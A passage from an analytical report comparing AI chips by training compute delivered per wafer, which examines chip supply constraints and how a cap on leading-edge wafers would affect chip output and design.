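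The Beam run restarted 103 times, roughly once every five hours. Half the restarts took more than 9.7 minutes to reach the next training step, and speed then typically took 50 minutes to return to 95% of normal. In 19 cases, the run crashed again before speed had recovered. About a third of the lost goodput came from the 1.7 days when Reflection used the cluster for other work.

Much of the remaining loss was avoidable. Reflection changed how often it saved progress, when alerts went off and how it detected faulty hardware, and goodput rose to 92.3% for the last fifth of the steps. Jouppi and colleagues report a similar 93% for Gemini 2.5, which Google trained on several 8,960-chip v5p pods. Gemini 1.0, trained at smaller scale on the TPU v4, reached 97%. Apple lost 21 minutes of training to a single failure while using 32,768 TPUs.

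Both systems also keep spare chips, which use wafer area without adding compute to the main run. Reflection used 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack and gave the rest low-priority work. An Ironwood pod can run four jobs of 2,048 chips each and still have 1,024 of its 9,216 chips in reserve. Both reserves are a ninth of the chips, so failures and spares have little effect on the comparison between a well-run GPU cluster and a well-run TPU pod.

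### Results from MLPerf Training

MLPerf Training is an industry benchmark that measures how long a system takes to train a given model to a set quality. The fastest times mostly go to the largest systems. According to Google Cloud, Google set four records with systems of up to 3,456 TPU v4s. Google Cloud's chart compared training times without adjusting for system size.

Larger systems also get less training done per chip. In the June 2026 round, 8,192 Blackwell-generation GPUs trained DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter MoE model, in 2.02 minutes, according to NVIDIA. In November, 1,024 B300s took 8.03 minutes. The larger system had eight times as many GPUs but was only about four times as fast, so each GPU contributed about half as much. A per-wafer comparison therefore needs results from systems with similar numbers of chips.

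NVIDIA (2026) compares Rubin with the B300 at equal GPU counts. Rubin was twice as fast on DeepSeek-V3 and 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast on the other six tests. A wafer yields about as many Rubins as B300s, so Rubin's speedup per wafer is also about 1.4 to 2 times. Rubin's peak is 1.6 times the B300's in BF16, 2.3 times in FP4 and 3.5 times in FP8. So far, training has sped up much less than Rubin's FP8 peak suggests, though Rubin's software is new and Nvidia has already shown faster unofficial results on three tests.

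AMD entered three of the June tests (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, *Technical Dive into AMD's MLPerf Training v6.0 Submission*, 2026). Digital Applied's *MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026), a weak source because it is a marketing blog, puts the MI355X 5% to 6% behind the B200 on the main language-model tests. The two chips have almost the same peak rating, so this would mean that AMD's chip now delivers about the same share of its peak in training as Nvidia's.

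Google (2026) published 10 results for Ironwood and Nvidia's Grace Blackwell GPUs in the November round. Nvidia's systems had the fastest time on every test, but those times depend on cluster size and don't show which chip is faster.

In Google's own tests of 7 nm chips, the TPU performed better against the GPU than their peak speeds would suggest. Google engineers reported in 2023 that TPU v4 systems were 1.2 to 1.7 times as fast as A100 systems of similar size, even though the v4's peak speed is 12% lower. Since the v4's die is under 600 square mm and the A100's is 826, the v4 was at least 1.7 to 2.3 times as fast per square mm (calculated), compared with only about 1.2 times at peak speeds. The tests used much smaller networks than current language models, so the advantage may not carry over to those models.

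### Delivered compute per wafer

Multiplying peak compute per wafer by MFU gives delivered compute per wafer. The AXLearn tests suit this calculation because the same models were run on several 5 nm-class chips. The table uses the best MFU for each chip and the lower-power B200, which fits the published MFU. The peak and delivered figures are calculated values in PFLOP/s per wafer.

| Model | Chip | Peak, BF16 | Best MFU | Delivered |
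|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | H100 | 40 | 55% | 22 |
| | TPU v5p | 23 | 66% | 15 |
| | Trainium2 | 23 | 24% | 5.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | H100 | 40 | 47% | 19 |
| | TPU v5p | 23 | 68% | 15 |
| | Trainium2 | 23 | 25% | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 30B | B200 | 43 | 20% | 8.8 |
| | TPU v5p | 23 | 32% | 7.1 |

On the central estimates, the v5p still trails the H100 in all three tests, but this result is uncertain because the v5p's die area is undisclosed. On the 70-billion-parameter model, a v5p wafer delivers between 0.6 and 1.2 times as much training compute as an H100 wafer. Trainium2 trails the H100 by a wide margin even at the smallest die size consistent with the evidence.

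The ranking reverses only if the custom chip's advantage in MFU is larger than its rival's advantage in peak compute per wafer. The next table shows the calculated MFU each custom chip would need to match the training compute delivered per wafer by the Nvidia chip at 40% MFU.

| Custom chip and Nvidia rival | MFU needed in BF16 | MFU needed in FP8 |
|---|---|---|
| TPU v5p and H100 | 71% | Over 100% |
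| Trainium2 and H100 | 71% | 73% |
| Trillium and H100 | 36% | 71% |
| Ironwood and Rubin | 41% | 89% |
| Trainium3 and Rubin | Over 100% | Over 100% |

Trillium and Ironwood are close enough to their rivals in BF16 that a small difference in MFU would decide the ranking. SemiAnalysis assumes an MFU of 40% for Ironwood and 30% for the B300. If those figures held and Rubin matched the B300, an Ironwood wafer would deliver 30 PFLOP/s in BF16 and a Rubin wafer 23. In FP8, Rubin would still lead, with 101 PFLOP/s to Ironwood's 60.

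The MLPerf results cast doubt on Rubin's FP8 lead. A B300 wafer has an FP8 peak of 97 PFLOP/s. If a Rubin wafer delivers 1.4 to 2 times as much in FP8 training, it is equivalent to a B300-type wafer with a peak of 135 to 195 PFLOP/s (calculated). Ironwood's peak of 151 PFLOP/s is inside that range, so Rubin and Ironwood would be roughly level if Ironwood matched the B300's MFU. It isn't clear how well the MLPerf gains carry over to large FP8 training runs, but Rubin's peak advantage of more than two to one probably overstates what developers get today.

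### The share due to software and skill

The choice of software can change MFU more than the choice between an H100 and a v5p. On the same H100 cluster, the best of four software packages trained the 7-billion-parameter model at 1.8 times the MFU of the worst. The v5p's best MFU was only 1.2 times the H100's best.

Running the same software on both chips can also skew the comparison. With Apple's package, the v5p's advantage over the H100 on the 70-billion-parameter model was 1.7 times. It fell to 1.4 times when the H100 used Megatron-LM, which works only on GPUs. In that test, the H100 therefore delivered about a sixth less performance with Apple's package than with Megatron-LM.

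Part of the v5p's remaining advantage comes from how the companies rate their chips. If the v5p can hold its rated speed and the H100 only 80% of it, that difference alone gives the v5p a 1.25-fold advantage in MFU. That would explain the whole gap on the smaller model and leave about 15% on the larger one to be explained by software, memory and network (calculated). The v5p's low peak also raises its MFU, because the chip has roughly half as much peak arithmetic per byte of memory bandwidth as the H100, which makes its multipliers easier to keep busy.

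Trainium2's low MFU looks more like a software problem. The chip needs fewer operations per byte than the H100 to run at full speed, yet it reached only about half the H100's MFU. Apple's software package was also the only one in the tests that supported Trainium2. If better software raised Trainium2's MFU to 47% on the larger model, a wafer would deliver about 11 PFLOP/s, still well short of the H100's 19 (calculated).

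Skilled engineers can close some of these gaps, and Patel and colleagues expect Anthropic to do well on TPUs because it employs former Google compiler experts. For inference, *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) reports that moving one communication step to Ironwood's SparseCores raised throughput by 4% to 14% for long prompts with short answers, and by 26% in a test with long answers.

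The skill may also become easier to obtain. *ForgeTrain* describes AI-written training frameworks for the H100 and for Ascend, Huawei's line of AI chips. If AI systems can tune software for any chip, Nvidia's advantage from mature software should shrink, but differences in sustained clock speed and memory bandwidth would remain.

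## What limits chip output now, and what a cap would make scarce

Until 2026, AI chip designers had little reason to save wafers. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used about a tenth of the world's N5 and N3 wafers in 2025, but around nine-tenths of its CoWoS packaging and HBM. Wafers have since become scarce, though they still cost little compared with the chips made from them. A wafer of Nvidia B200s costs about $17,000, and the finished chips sell for roughly 40 times as much. If a wafer cap limited production, most of that difference would become the value of the right to use the wafer.

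### Wafers, packaging and memory in 2025

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of what the four designers used and spent in 2025. The last column is calculated.

| Component | Share of world supply | Spending ($ billion) | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers (N5 and N3) | About 10% | 7.0 | 13% |
| CoWoS packaging | About 87% | 8.3 | 16% |
| HBM | About 90% | 31.5 | 60% |
| Other parts | – | 5.3 | 10% |
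| Total | – | 52.1 | |

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI put the wafer share at 12% rather than 10%, mainly because it divided by a smaller supply. It assumed that factories finish the logic dies about 16 weeks before a chip ships, so it compared the chips of 2025 with the 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers made from about September 2024 to August 2025. The later version assumes a lag of 10 weeks and uses the supply of calendar 2025, which was 3.8 million wafers. The shares work out to about 400,000 wafers in the earlier version and 380,000 in the later one (calculated), so the two nearly agree on the number of wafers. Both leave out CPUs, network chips and the AI chips of other designers.

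Packaging was the tightest constraint at first. The four designers used 98% to 99% of the supply of CoWoS packaging around the start of 2025, but only 84% by the last quarter, after TSMC expanded capacity. By then they were using 97% of the world's HBM. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) calls logic wafers a "softer constraint" because AI chip designers could outbid phone and PC makers for existing capacity. There were few other buyers to outbid for HBM and CoWoS.

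### How little a smaller die would save

Designers also had little financial incentive to use less silicon. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates that the two logic dies account for only $900 of that cost, and the HBM for $2,900.

If Nvidia could shrink both of the B200's dies by 20% without making them slower, a wafer would hold 78 candidate dies instead of 60. The smaller dies would also have fewer defects, so each working die would cost about 28% less. Nvidia would save around $250 per B200, which is 4% of the production cost and less than 1% of the selling price (calculated). A 10% discount on HBM would save more. Across all four designers, the same 20% shrink would have saved about $2 billion of the $52.1 billion they spent on components.

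Chip designers had a reason to use silicon well even without a wafer cap, because the reticle limit restricts the size of a die. Once a die reaches that limit, its designer can make the package faster only by getting more compute from each square millimeter or by adding another die, which makes packaging harder. Scarce HBM and packaging added to this pressure, since a faster package does more work with the same memory stacks. Designers have therefore already made many of the improvements that a wafer cap would encourage.

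The reticle limit gives designers a reason to make each die faster, but it doesn't limit wafer use, because they can still add dies, as Nvidia did with Blackwell. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese report on TSMC's October earnings call, says the company now mass-produces packages of five times the reticle area and is developing versions of 9 and 14 times. Larger packages make it easier to add dies, which weakens the pressure to improve each one.

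### The wafer shortage of 2026

Leading-edge wafers became scarce in 2026, mostly because Nvidia, Google and Amazon all moved to N3 at about the same time. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, for SemiAnalysis, 2026) estimates that AI uses just under 60% of N3 output in 2026, including CPUs and network chips, and projects 86% for 2027. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026) puts TSMC's N3 capacity in the second quarter at 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month. If that rate held all year, AI would use about 1.2 million N3 wafers in 2026 (calculated), three times what the four designers used for their N5 and N3 chips in 2025.

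The shortage has lasted through the year. On 4 December, at a ceremony for a new TSMC factory in Arizona, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, publicly asked for more wafers. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, answered that there were none left, according to 何 (2026), in *科技巨頭爭搶晶圓產能 魏哲家直言「台積電一片都不剩」*. Shilov (2026), in *'Remember his face'*, reports that Wei blamed the makers of chipmaking tools. Chiam and colleagues had blamed a lack of cleanroom space, and both explanations could be true.

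Analysts disagree about which input is now scarcest. Chiam and colleagues named N3 wafers in March, while Tom's Hardware named packaging in May. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* points to HBM, citing a forecast that the shortfall in CoWoS packaging would shrink from about 20% to 10% during 2026. Cyprus Mail's *AI bottlenecks set to continue until 2027, Omdia says* (2026) reports that the research firm Omdia expects all three to remain short until at least 2027. The case for packaging is the weakest, because TSMC has expanded its packaging capacity quickly and other companies can do some of the packaging.

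TSMC largely rations its wafers among customers. In June, CEO C.C. Wei told shareholders that TSMC would keep prices stable despite the shortage (Morales, 2026, *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, 'It will be a long time'*). A week later, TechNode reported that N3 prices could rise by 15%. That increase would add only about $3,000 to a $20,000 wafer, or $155 to each Rubin GPU (calculated). At the December ceremony, Wei called Apple, AMD and Nvidia good friends and asked what the others would do if one customer got everything.

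TSMC doesn't publish each customer's share of wafers, so the best guide to the split between Nvidia and the custom-chip designers is packaging:

| Customer | CoWoS wafers, 2025 | CoWoS wafers, 2026 | Growth (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 377,000 | 595,000 | 58% |
| Broadcom, which co-designs Google's TPUs | 96,000 | 150,000 | 56% |
| AMD | 55,000 | 105,000 | 91% |

The growth rates are rough because the figures come from different sources. The 2026 allocations are from Tom's Hardware, while the 2025 figures are from JP Morgan for Broadcom and Epoch AI for the others. The rates suggest that TSMC has expanded Nvidia's and Broadcom's packaging at about the same pace, which leaves Nvidia with around 60% of the total. Wafer allocations may be changing faster. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that Nvidia and Apple still dominate, but that Amazon's chip division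 has obtained more N3 capacity. 何 reports that Broadcom has become one of TSMC's three largest customers because of its custom chips for Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Rationing already gives designers a reason to increase compute per wafer, since a company that can't get more wafers can only get more compute from the ones it has. But a new design takes two to three years, and designers may expect the shortage to end before it is ready. TSMC plans to start production at its second Arizona factory in the third quarter of 2027 and at an additional N3 factory in Taiwan in the first half of 2028, according to 张. A long-term cap would give designers a much stronger reason to redesign a chip.

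### What buyers of custom chips want

Cloud companies develop custom chips mainly to lower the cost of each unit of work, use less power and avoid paying Nvidia's profit margin. Using fewer wafers contributes little to any of these.

Nvidia's gross margin is by far the largest part of a B200's price. Epoch AI reports selling prices of $30,000 to $40,000, which implies a margin of around 80% on the chip. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia probably earns less than this in practice because it mostly sells Blackwell in larger systems.

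If a custom chip matched the B200 but got half as much compute from each wafer, its logic dies would cost $1,800 instead of $900. That would raise the production cost to $7,300 if nothing else changed. Assuming the company that helped design it took a 50% gross margin, the buyer would pay $14,600, which is still less than half the price of a B200. This calculation excludes development costs. A cloud company can therefore waste a lot of silicon and still save money, which helps explain why Amazon can do well with Trainium despite its low compute per wafer.

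The companies' own claims are also about cost. Tom's Hardware reports Google's claim that its total cost of owning an Ironwood chip is about 44% lower than for a GB200 server. Microsoft claims that its Maia 200 provides 30% more performance per dollar than the best hardware it already had. Neither claim comes from an independent test.

Power efficiency can conflict with saving wafers. A chip with a slower clock usually does more work per unit of energy, but more silicon is needed to reach the same total speed. A chip can also achieve both goals. Maia 200 provides at least 10 PFLOP/s in FP4 at 750 watts, while the B200 uses 1,200 watts for 10 PFLOP/s. Maia 200 has an advantage because it uses a newer process.

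### The scarcity value of a capped wafer

The scarcity value of a wafer is the most a designer would pay, on top of the wafer's normal price, for permission to use one more:

scarcity value = packages per wafer × (selling price − other production costs per package) − wafer price

For the B200, the earlier estimate of 19.3 working packages per wafer gives these results, using the midpoint of the reported selling prices:

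| Item | Per wafer (calculated) |
|---|---|
| Sales of 19.3 B200s at $35,000 each | $676,000 |
| HBM, packaging and other costs at $5,500 each | −$106,000 |
| Wafer | −$17,000 |
| Scarcity value | About $550,000 |

The permission would be worth more than 30 times the price of the wafer. It would be worth about $460,000 if each chip sold for $30,000, and about $650,000 if each sold for $40,000.

Yields make a larger difference. Epoch AI assumes that about 60% of B200 dies work and that 65% to 95% of packages survive assembly. If 80% survive, a wafer provides about 14 B200s and the scarcity value falls to $410,000. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a quarter of the N3 wafers used for smartphones, about 109,000 wafers, could instead make 0.7 million of the newer Rubins. That is only 6.4 per wafer, a third of the number estimated from Rubin's die size, perhaps because they include the CPUs and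 network chips that accompany each GPU or assume poor early yields. With 6.4 B200s per wafer, the scarcity value would still be $170,000, ten times the price of the wafer.

The next table shows what 10% more compute per wafer would be worth to the designer. The benefit is a lower cost of producing the same total compute if there is no cap, and extra compute to sell if there is one.

| Source of the extra 10% | Worth per wafer without a cap | Worth per wafer with a binding cap |
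|---|---|---|
| Smaller dies, so 10% more packages | $1,500 | $57,000 |
| Faster dies, so each package is worth 10% more | $11,000 | $68,000 |

All four figures are calculated. Faster dies are worth more than smaller ones with or without the cap, because they need no extra HBM or packaging. The cap raises the value of smaller dies much more, by almost 40-fold. Under a cap of 100,000 wafers a year, a 10% improvement would be worth $5.7 billion to $6.8 billion annually, enough to pay for design changes that make no commercial sense today.

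These calculations hold the price of compute constant, but a strict cap would probably raise both that price and the scarcity value. On the other hand, today's price reflects Nvidia's market power and pays for its software and research, so a buyer who could get equally good chips elsewhere would value the wafer less.

The rules of the cap would determine who profits from the scarcity. If a government auctioned permits, it would collect most of the profit. If TSMC kept its prices low and rationed wafers, the designers would keep the profit. In both cases, a designer would gain from increasing compute per wafer, unless regulators responded by cutting the allocations of efficient designers.

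If designers could trade their permits, wafers would tend to go to chips with high compute per wafer. A B200 sells for about $14,000 per PFLOP/s of BF16 compute. At that price, the chips from a Trainium2 wafer would be worth about $320,000, less than half as much as those from a B200 wafer (calculated). Trainium2's low MFU would lower their value further. Nvidia could then outbid Amazon for wafers, even though Amazon avoids paying Nvidia's margin by designing its own chips.

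### When a cap would have no effect

A wafer cap reduces chip output only if wafers run out before HBM, packaging and power do. In 2025, the four designers' chips used about 380,000 wafers, along with 90% of the world's HBM and 87% of its CoWoS packaging capacity. With the same mix of chips, the HBM would have run out at about 420,000 wafers and the packaging at about 440,000 (calculated). A cap of 500,000 wafers would therefore not have reduced output, and the scarcity value of a wafer would have been zero.

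A cap of 300,000 would have reduced output by about a fifth and left some HBM unused. Designers could then have used smaller dies to make up to 40% more packages from each wafer (420,000 ÷ 300,000) before they ran out of HBM. After that, they could have added compute only by making each package faster, or by putting less memory in each one so that they could make more.

If HBM and wafers are both scarce, memory makers can take part of the scarcity value by raising their prices. Tripling the price of HBM would add about $5,800 to the cost of a B200 and lower the scarcity value of its wafer from $550,000 to about $440,000 (calculated). HBM supply is hard to expand quickly. Chiam and colleagues estimate that HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory, a ratio that could reach nearly four with the newest generation. Ordinary memory has also become at least as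 profitable as HBM, so memory makers have less reason to switch production.

Packaging is less likely to remain the limit under a cap. Chiam and colleagues explain that TSMC already plans its CoWoS capacity around the supply of N3 wafers, because packaging lines are useless without dies to package.

Power could be the limit in some places, but it doesn't seem to be the main limit at present. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* quotes Wei saying in January 2026 that cloud companies had planned their power supplies five or six years earlier and now saw TSMC's silicon as the bottleneck. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its AI chips, so the B200s from one wafer would need about 46 kW, and those from 400,000 wafers 18.5 GW. If the world could connect only 10 GW of new AI data centres in a year, chips from about 216,000 wafers would use all of it (calculated).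 A cap above that number would not reduce the compute in operation, though companies could stockpile the extra chips.

A cap that has no effect at first can limit output later, as other supplies grow. TSMC aims to raise CoWoS capacity from about 70,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 120,000 or more in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. A cap of 500,000 wafers would have been too loose to matter in 2025, but it is less than half of what AI is now likely to use on N3 alone.

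## How chip designs would change under a wafer cap

If a cap fixed the number of wafers, companies could get about an eighth more BF16 compute by using every wafer for the best existing designs. New designs might add another 40% after two or three years. By these rough estimates, the two gains together are smaller than the gain from one step in manufacturing, from N5 to N3. Much of the redesign would probably produce leaner GPUs and TPUs rather than a new kind of training chip.

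### Nvidia's chips for China

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of AI chips that exceeded thresholds for both performance and the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia then offered China the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links but the same speed in AI arithmetic. The think tank IFP reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models largely on H800s and H20s, a later Nvidia design for China.

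In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the link-speed test and added a performance-density test to stop buyers from combining many small chips. According to Export Compliance Daily, officials said the density threshold would also catch the A800 and H800. Dropping the link-speed test alone was enough to catch the A800, because the chip's performance score of 4,992 already exceeded the 4,800 threshold (calculated).

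Nvidia adapted again within weeks. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) reported on 9 November, in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, that Nvidia already had samples of three replacements. The most powerful, the H20, uses the same die as the H100 but peaks at only 296 TFLOP/s, according to Wccftech. Appuals' *NVIDIA Readies At Least 3 New Hopper AI GPUs* gives its performance density as 2.9, which implies that the 296 is an 8-bit rating. That would make its performance score 2,368 (calculated), just under the 2,400 at which it would have needed a licence. Its density is also just under the limit of 3.2 for chips with that score.

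The density rule therefore led Nvidia to use silicon less efficiently. A wafer of H20s provides about 12 PFLOP/s in FP8, compared with 81 for a wafer of H100s (calculated assuming the same yield). But the rule didn't limit memory speed, and Patel and colleagues found the H20 over 20% faster than the H100 at running language models. Designers under a wafer cap would likewise use more of whatever the cap didn't limit, such as power, memory and older wafers.

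Nvidia's H20, made to comply with export rules, is a poor guide to how quickly chip designs would change under a wafer cap. Nvidia could produce the H20 quickly because it only had to limit an existing die. A wafer cap would require faster or smaller dies, which take years to design. The export rules also set limits for each chip, so Nvidia could sell as many compliant chips as it liked.

### Japanese cars under a quota

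Japan's limit on car exports to the United States is closer to a wafer cap, because it restricted the number of units but not their quality. From April 1981, Japan's trade ministry capped the number of cars each company could export. In *Product variety, trade, and growth*, Feenstra writes that many models became heavier and more powerful, with features such as air conditioning as standard.

In *Measuring the Welfare Effect of Quality Change*, Feenstra (1993) estimated how much of the price increase came from these improvements. He used a statistical model of prices to value each car's weight, size, horsepower and equipment. Between 1980 and 1985, prices rose 49% for a comparable mix of models, and quality rose 26%. Quality rose 1.3% in the year before the quota and 7.4% in the quota's first year.

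Average quality per car sold rose somewhat more, by 31%, because buyers also switched to better models. That shift added only about 4% beyond the improvement in the models themselves (calculated). The shift began early. Macmillan's *U.S. Imports of Japanese Autos* shows that between 1979 and 1982, sales grew most for the models with the lowest fuel economy, such as the Nissan Maxima and Toyota Cressida.

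Carmakers had a reason to improve each car because the right to export it was worth the same however much the car cost to make. Feenstra estimates that value at $434 in 1981 and $1,096 in 1984. If a car costs $5,000 to make and the right to export it is worth $1,000, adding $500 of equipment raises the production cost by 10% but the total cost by only 8.3%. The effect would be much stronger for AI chips. At the scarcity value estimated earlier, each B200 would use about $28,500 of wafer rights on top of a production cost of $6,400, so spending 10% more on production would raise the total by less than 2% (calculated).

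A proportional tax doesn't have this effect, because it also taxes the extra equipment. Japanese compact trucks faced a 25% tariff instead of a quota, and Feenstra (1988), in *Quality Change Under Trade Restraints in Japanese Autos*, found no clear change in their quality. A government that wanted less AI compute without encouraging denser chips could therefore tax chips in proportion to their price or speed.

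The analogy with carmakers has limits. Carmakers could add air conditioning to an existing model, but a chip designer can't add multipliers to a finished die. Two slow chips can often do the work of one fast chip, whereas two small cars don't replace a large one. Chip designers also have fewer easy improvements left than the carmakers had, because the reticle limit pushed them to use silicon well long before any cap.

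### Huawei's response to scarce silicon and memory

Huawei already designs AI chips under tight manufacturing limits, because export controls keep it from using TSMC's processes and restrict its supply of HBM. Epoch AI reports that Huawei shrank the two logic dies in its main AI chip from about 665 square mm each to about 400, probably to improve yield. If defects are twice as common as assumed for TSMC, the smaller dies would give about a third more working silicon per wafer. This figure is calculated with defects fatal in 40% of each die's area.

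Huawei also made two versions of the new chip, the Ascend 950, with the same compute die. One is for processing prompts and apparently uses ordinary memory instead of HBM. The other has HBM and suits text generation, which depends more on memory speed. Sharing the die lets Huawei handle both jobs without paying for two processor designs.

Huawei plans to quadruple performance per chip by 2028, and Epoch AI expects most of the gain to come from putting more silicon in each package. The denser process Huawei will probably adopt should fit only about 20% more transistors into the same area. More silicon per package would not increase compute per wafer, so Huawei's experience is better evidence for smaller dies than for large gains from redesign. But it isn't a direct test of a wafer cap, because memory is currently Huawei's tightest constraint.

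### The possible responses

The table lists what designers could do under a cap. The gains are calculated from earlier results, and many overlap. The delays are estimates based on the two to three years it takes to develop and deploy a new chip.

| Response | Gain in compute per wafer | Main cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give wafers to the best existing designs | About 1.1 times, for an assumed mix | Moving software | Up to a year |
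| Train in shorter number formats | Up to 2 times or more per step | Rounding errors | Months |
| Raise clocks and power limits | About 1.1 times | Much more power | Months |
| Remove 64-bit and other general circuits | 1.1 to 1.2 times | Lost scientific and graphics uses | 2–3 years |
| Enlarge matrix units | Up to 2 times at peak, less in use | Less memory per operation | 2–3 years |
| Use smaller dies | Up to 1.3 times | More connections in the package | 2–3 years |
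| Move I/O and memory circuits elsewhere | 1.05 to 1.25 times | More wafers in total | 2–3 years |
| Build separate training chips | Unknown | A second design and its software | 2–3 years |
| Move from N5 to N3 | About 1.8 times | Scarcer, more expensive wafers | 2–3 years |

The first three responses would be quick and wouldn't require new chip designs. TSMC could make more wafers of an existing design, though the buyer might have to adapt its software. Shorter number formats need only software changes on chips that support them, but leading developers already train partly in FP8. Higher power limits would increase compute by about a tenth, as they did for AMD's MI355X.

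**General circuits.** Nvidia has already cut most of the 64-bit arithmetic from the B300. If the earlier A100 estimate excludes that arithmetic, the possible gain falls from 16–43% to 11–23% (calculated).

**Matrix units.** Google roughly doubled peak compute per wafer from the v5p to Trillium, partly with larger matrix units. The extra multipliers are useful only if memory can supply them with data. According to Epoch AI, memory is already so scarce that Nvidia is lowering the memory specification of next year's flagship GPU.

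**Memory circuits.** In August 2026, NVIDIA announced a type of HBM that has the memory controller on the base die, the logic chip at the bottom of each memory stack, instead of in its usual place on the compute die. NVIDIA claims this frees up to 25% more area on the compute die, and Marvell's *Custom HBM Compute Architecture* makes a similar claim for its own version.

These claims are hard to check. Counterpoint Research could confirm only a 67% cut in memory interface area, which it calculated from the number of pins. It notes that NVIDIA's other figures are relative to standard HBM4E, which isn't shipping yet. Tom's Hardware puts an HBM4 interface at 15 square mm. On a package with eight stacks and two 814 square mm dies, a 67% cut would save about 80 square mm, or 5% of the compute silicon (calculated). Moving the controllers would save more, but saving 25% of the total die area would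 mean freeing about 400 square mm.

Google's 8t and 8i are the best example of using a separate chip for training, but Google hasn't published the die areas needed to measure the gain. In *Google Splits Its TPU Line to Enter the Era of Agentic Silicon*, Burke (2026) questions whether the split produces a lasting advantage or mainly adds engineering work. He also warns that the extra complexity could make TPUs harder to use for customers without close support from a leading AI lab.

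Newer processes may bring smaller gains than the move from N5 to N3 did. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's 2028 GPU, Feynman, to stack two layers of logic made on TSMC's A16 process, with over 500 million transistors per square mm in total. That implies at least 250 million per layer, perhaps only 12% more than N3P's 224 million (calculated). Stacking raises compute per package, but each layer needs its own wafer area.

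Some newer processes also improve chips by moving the power wiring to the back of the die, as Intel's 18A does and A16 will. Intel (2025) says this lets designers fill up to 10% more of the area with logic cells and adds up to 4% to performance at the same power. Together, these gains would raise compute per wafer by at most 14% (calculated).

### A scenario with 100,000 wafers

Suppose a cap allows 100,000 wafers a year from the N5 and N3 families for the compute dies of AI chips. No source gives the exact split between designs, so the split in the table is an assumption. Nvidia gets 62% of the wafers, close to its share of TSMC's packaging. Rubins make up about a fifth of its chips, which gives an average of 3.7 H100s' worth of FP8 compute per chip. Epoch AI's estimates for Nvidia's 2026 output imply an average of 3.9.

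The companies then move wafers to the design with the most BF16 compute per wafer, without changing the number of N5 or N3 wafers. AMD's allocation stays the same for now because its compute-per-wafer figure leaves out the N6 base dies. Compute is in millions of PFLOP/s, and all results are calculated.

| Chip | Process | Wafers today | BF16 compute today | Wafers after reallocation | BF16 compute after |
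|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | N5 family | 50,000 | 2.40 | 60,000 | 2.88 |
| Trillium | N5 family | 5,000 | 0.23 | 0 | 0 |
| Trainium2 | N5 family | 5,000 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| Nvidia Rubin | N3 family | 12,000 | 0.92 | 36,000 | 2.77 |
| Ironwood | N3 family | 14,000 | 1.06 | 0 | 0 |
| Trainium3 | N3 family | 10,000 | 0.23 | 0 | 0 |
| AMD MI355X | N3 family | 4,000 | 0.58 | 4,000 | 0.58 |
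| Total | | 100,000 | 5.53 | 100,000 | 6.23 |

Reallocating wafers raises total compute by 13%. About 96% of the gain comes from taking wafers from Amazon's Trainium chips, so in this case a cap would move production from custom chips to GPUs. Moving Google's wafers to Nvidia adds almost nothing because Ironwood and Rubin provide nearly equal BF16 compute per wafer.

The result changes if the companies compare delivered compute. If Ironwood reached an MFU of 40%, Trainium 25% and the other chips 30%, the N3 wafers that went to Rubin would go to Ironwood instead, and total delivered compute would rise by 22%. Small differences in software could therefore determine whether a cap favoured GPUs or TPUs.

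Reallocation also requires companies to trade their wafer allocations. If regulators fixed each company's share, as Japan's trade ministry did for carmakers, there would be no gain in this scenario, because no company has two designs on the same process.

Redesign could add more, but the estimate is less certain. The next table combines four changes that would keep a training chip reasonably balanced. In the low case, only one of them helps.

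| Change | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer general circuits | 1.05 | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| Memory circuits moved off the compute die | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.25 |
| Smaller dies | 1.00 | 1.15 | 1.30 |
| Higher clocks and power | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| Combined gain from redesign | 1.05 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Redesign and reallocation together | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.5 |

The high case is unlikely, since it assumes every change succeeds fully and none overlap. In the central case, redesign and reallocation together raise compute by about 60%. Moving a chip from N5 to N3 should raise its compute by about 80% without any improvement in the design. But only 60,000 of the scenario's wafers are N5, so moving them all to N3 would raise total compute by 40%, about as much as redesign alone does in the central case.

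Number formats could matter more than either. The same 100,000 wafers provide 13.5 million PFLOP/s in FP8, 2.4 times their BF16 total. A government that used BF16 figures to estimate the effect of a cap would therefore underestimate the compute available to developers who train in FP8.

### Reasons designs might not change much

Under a wafer cap, even a small gain could justify a new chip. GPUs already get nearly all their peak speed from matrix units, so removing other circuits may help only a little, but with 100,000 wafers a year, a 10% improvement could be worth more than $5 billion annually. Nvidia could also get this improvement by trimming its own GPUs, so it needn't come from custom chips.

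A stronger reason for caution is that AI algorithms change. A chip that enters development today will go into use in two or three years, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that AI hardware generally lasts several years after that. Its designer must guess what models will need five or more years from now. Google's v5p may be an example of this risk, since it dates from a time when recommendation models mattered more.

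A simple formula shows how much risk a designer can accept:

break-even probability = (gain − 1) ÷ (gain − fallback)

A specialised chip that runs today's algorithms 1.2 times as fast as a GPU, but would run at half a GPU's speed if the algorithms changed, is the better choice only if the probability of such a change is below 29%. If the chip is 1.4 times as fast on today's algorithms, the limit rises to 44% (calculated).

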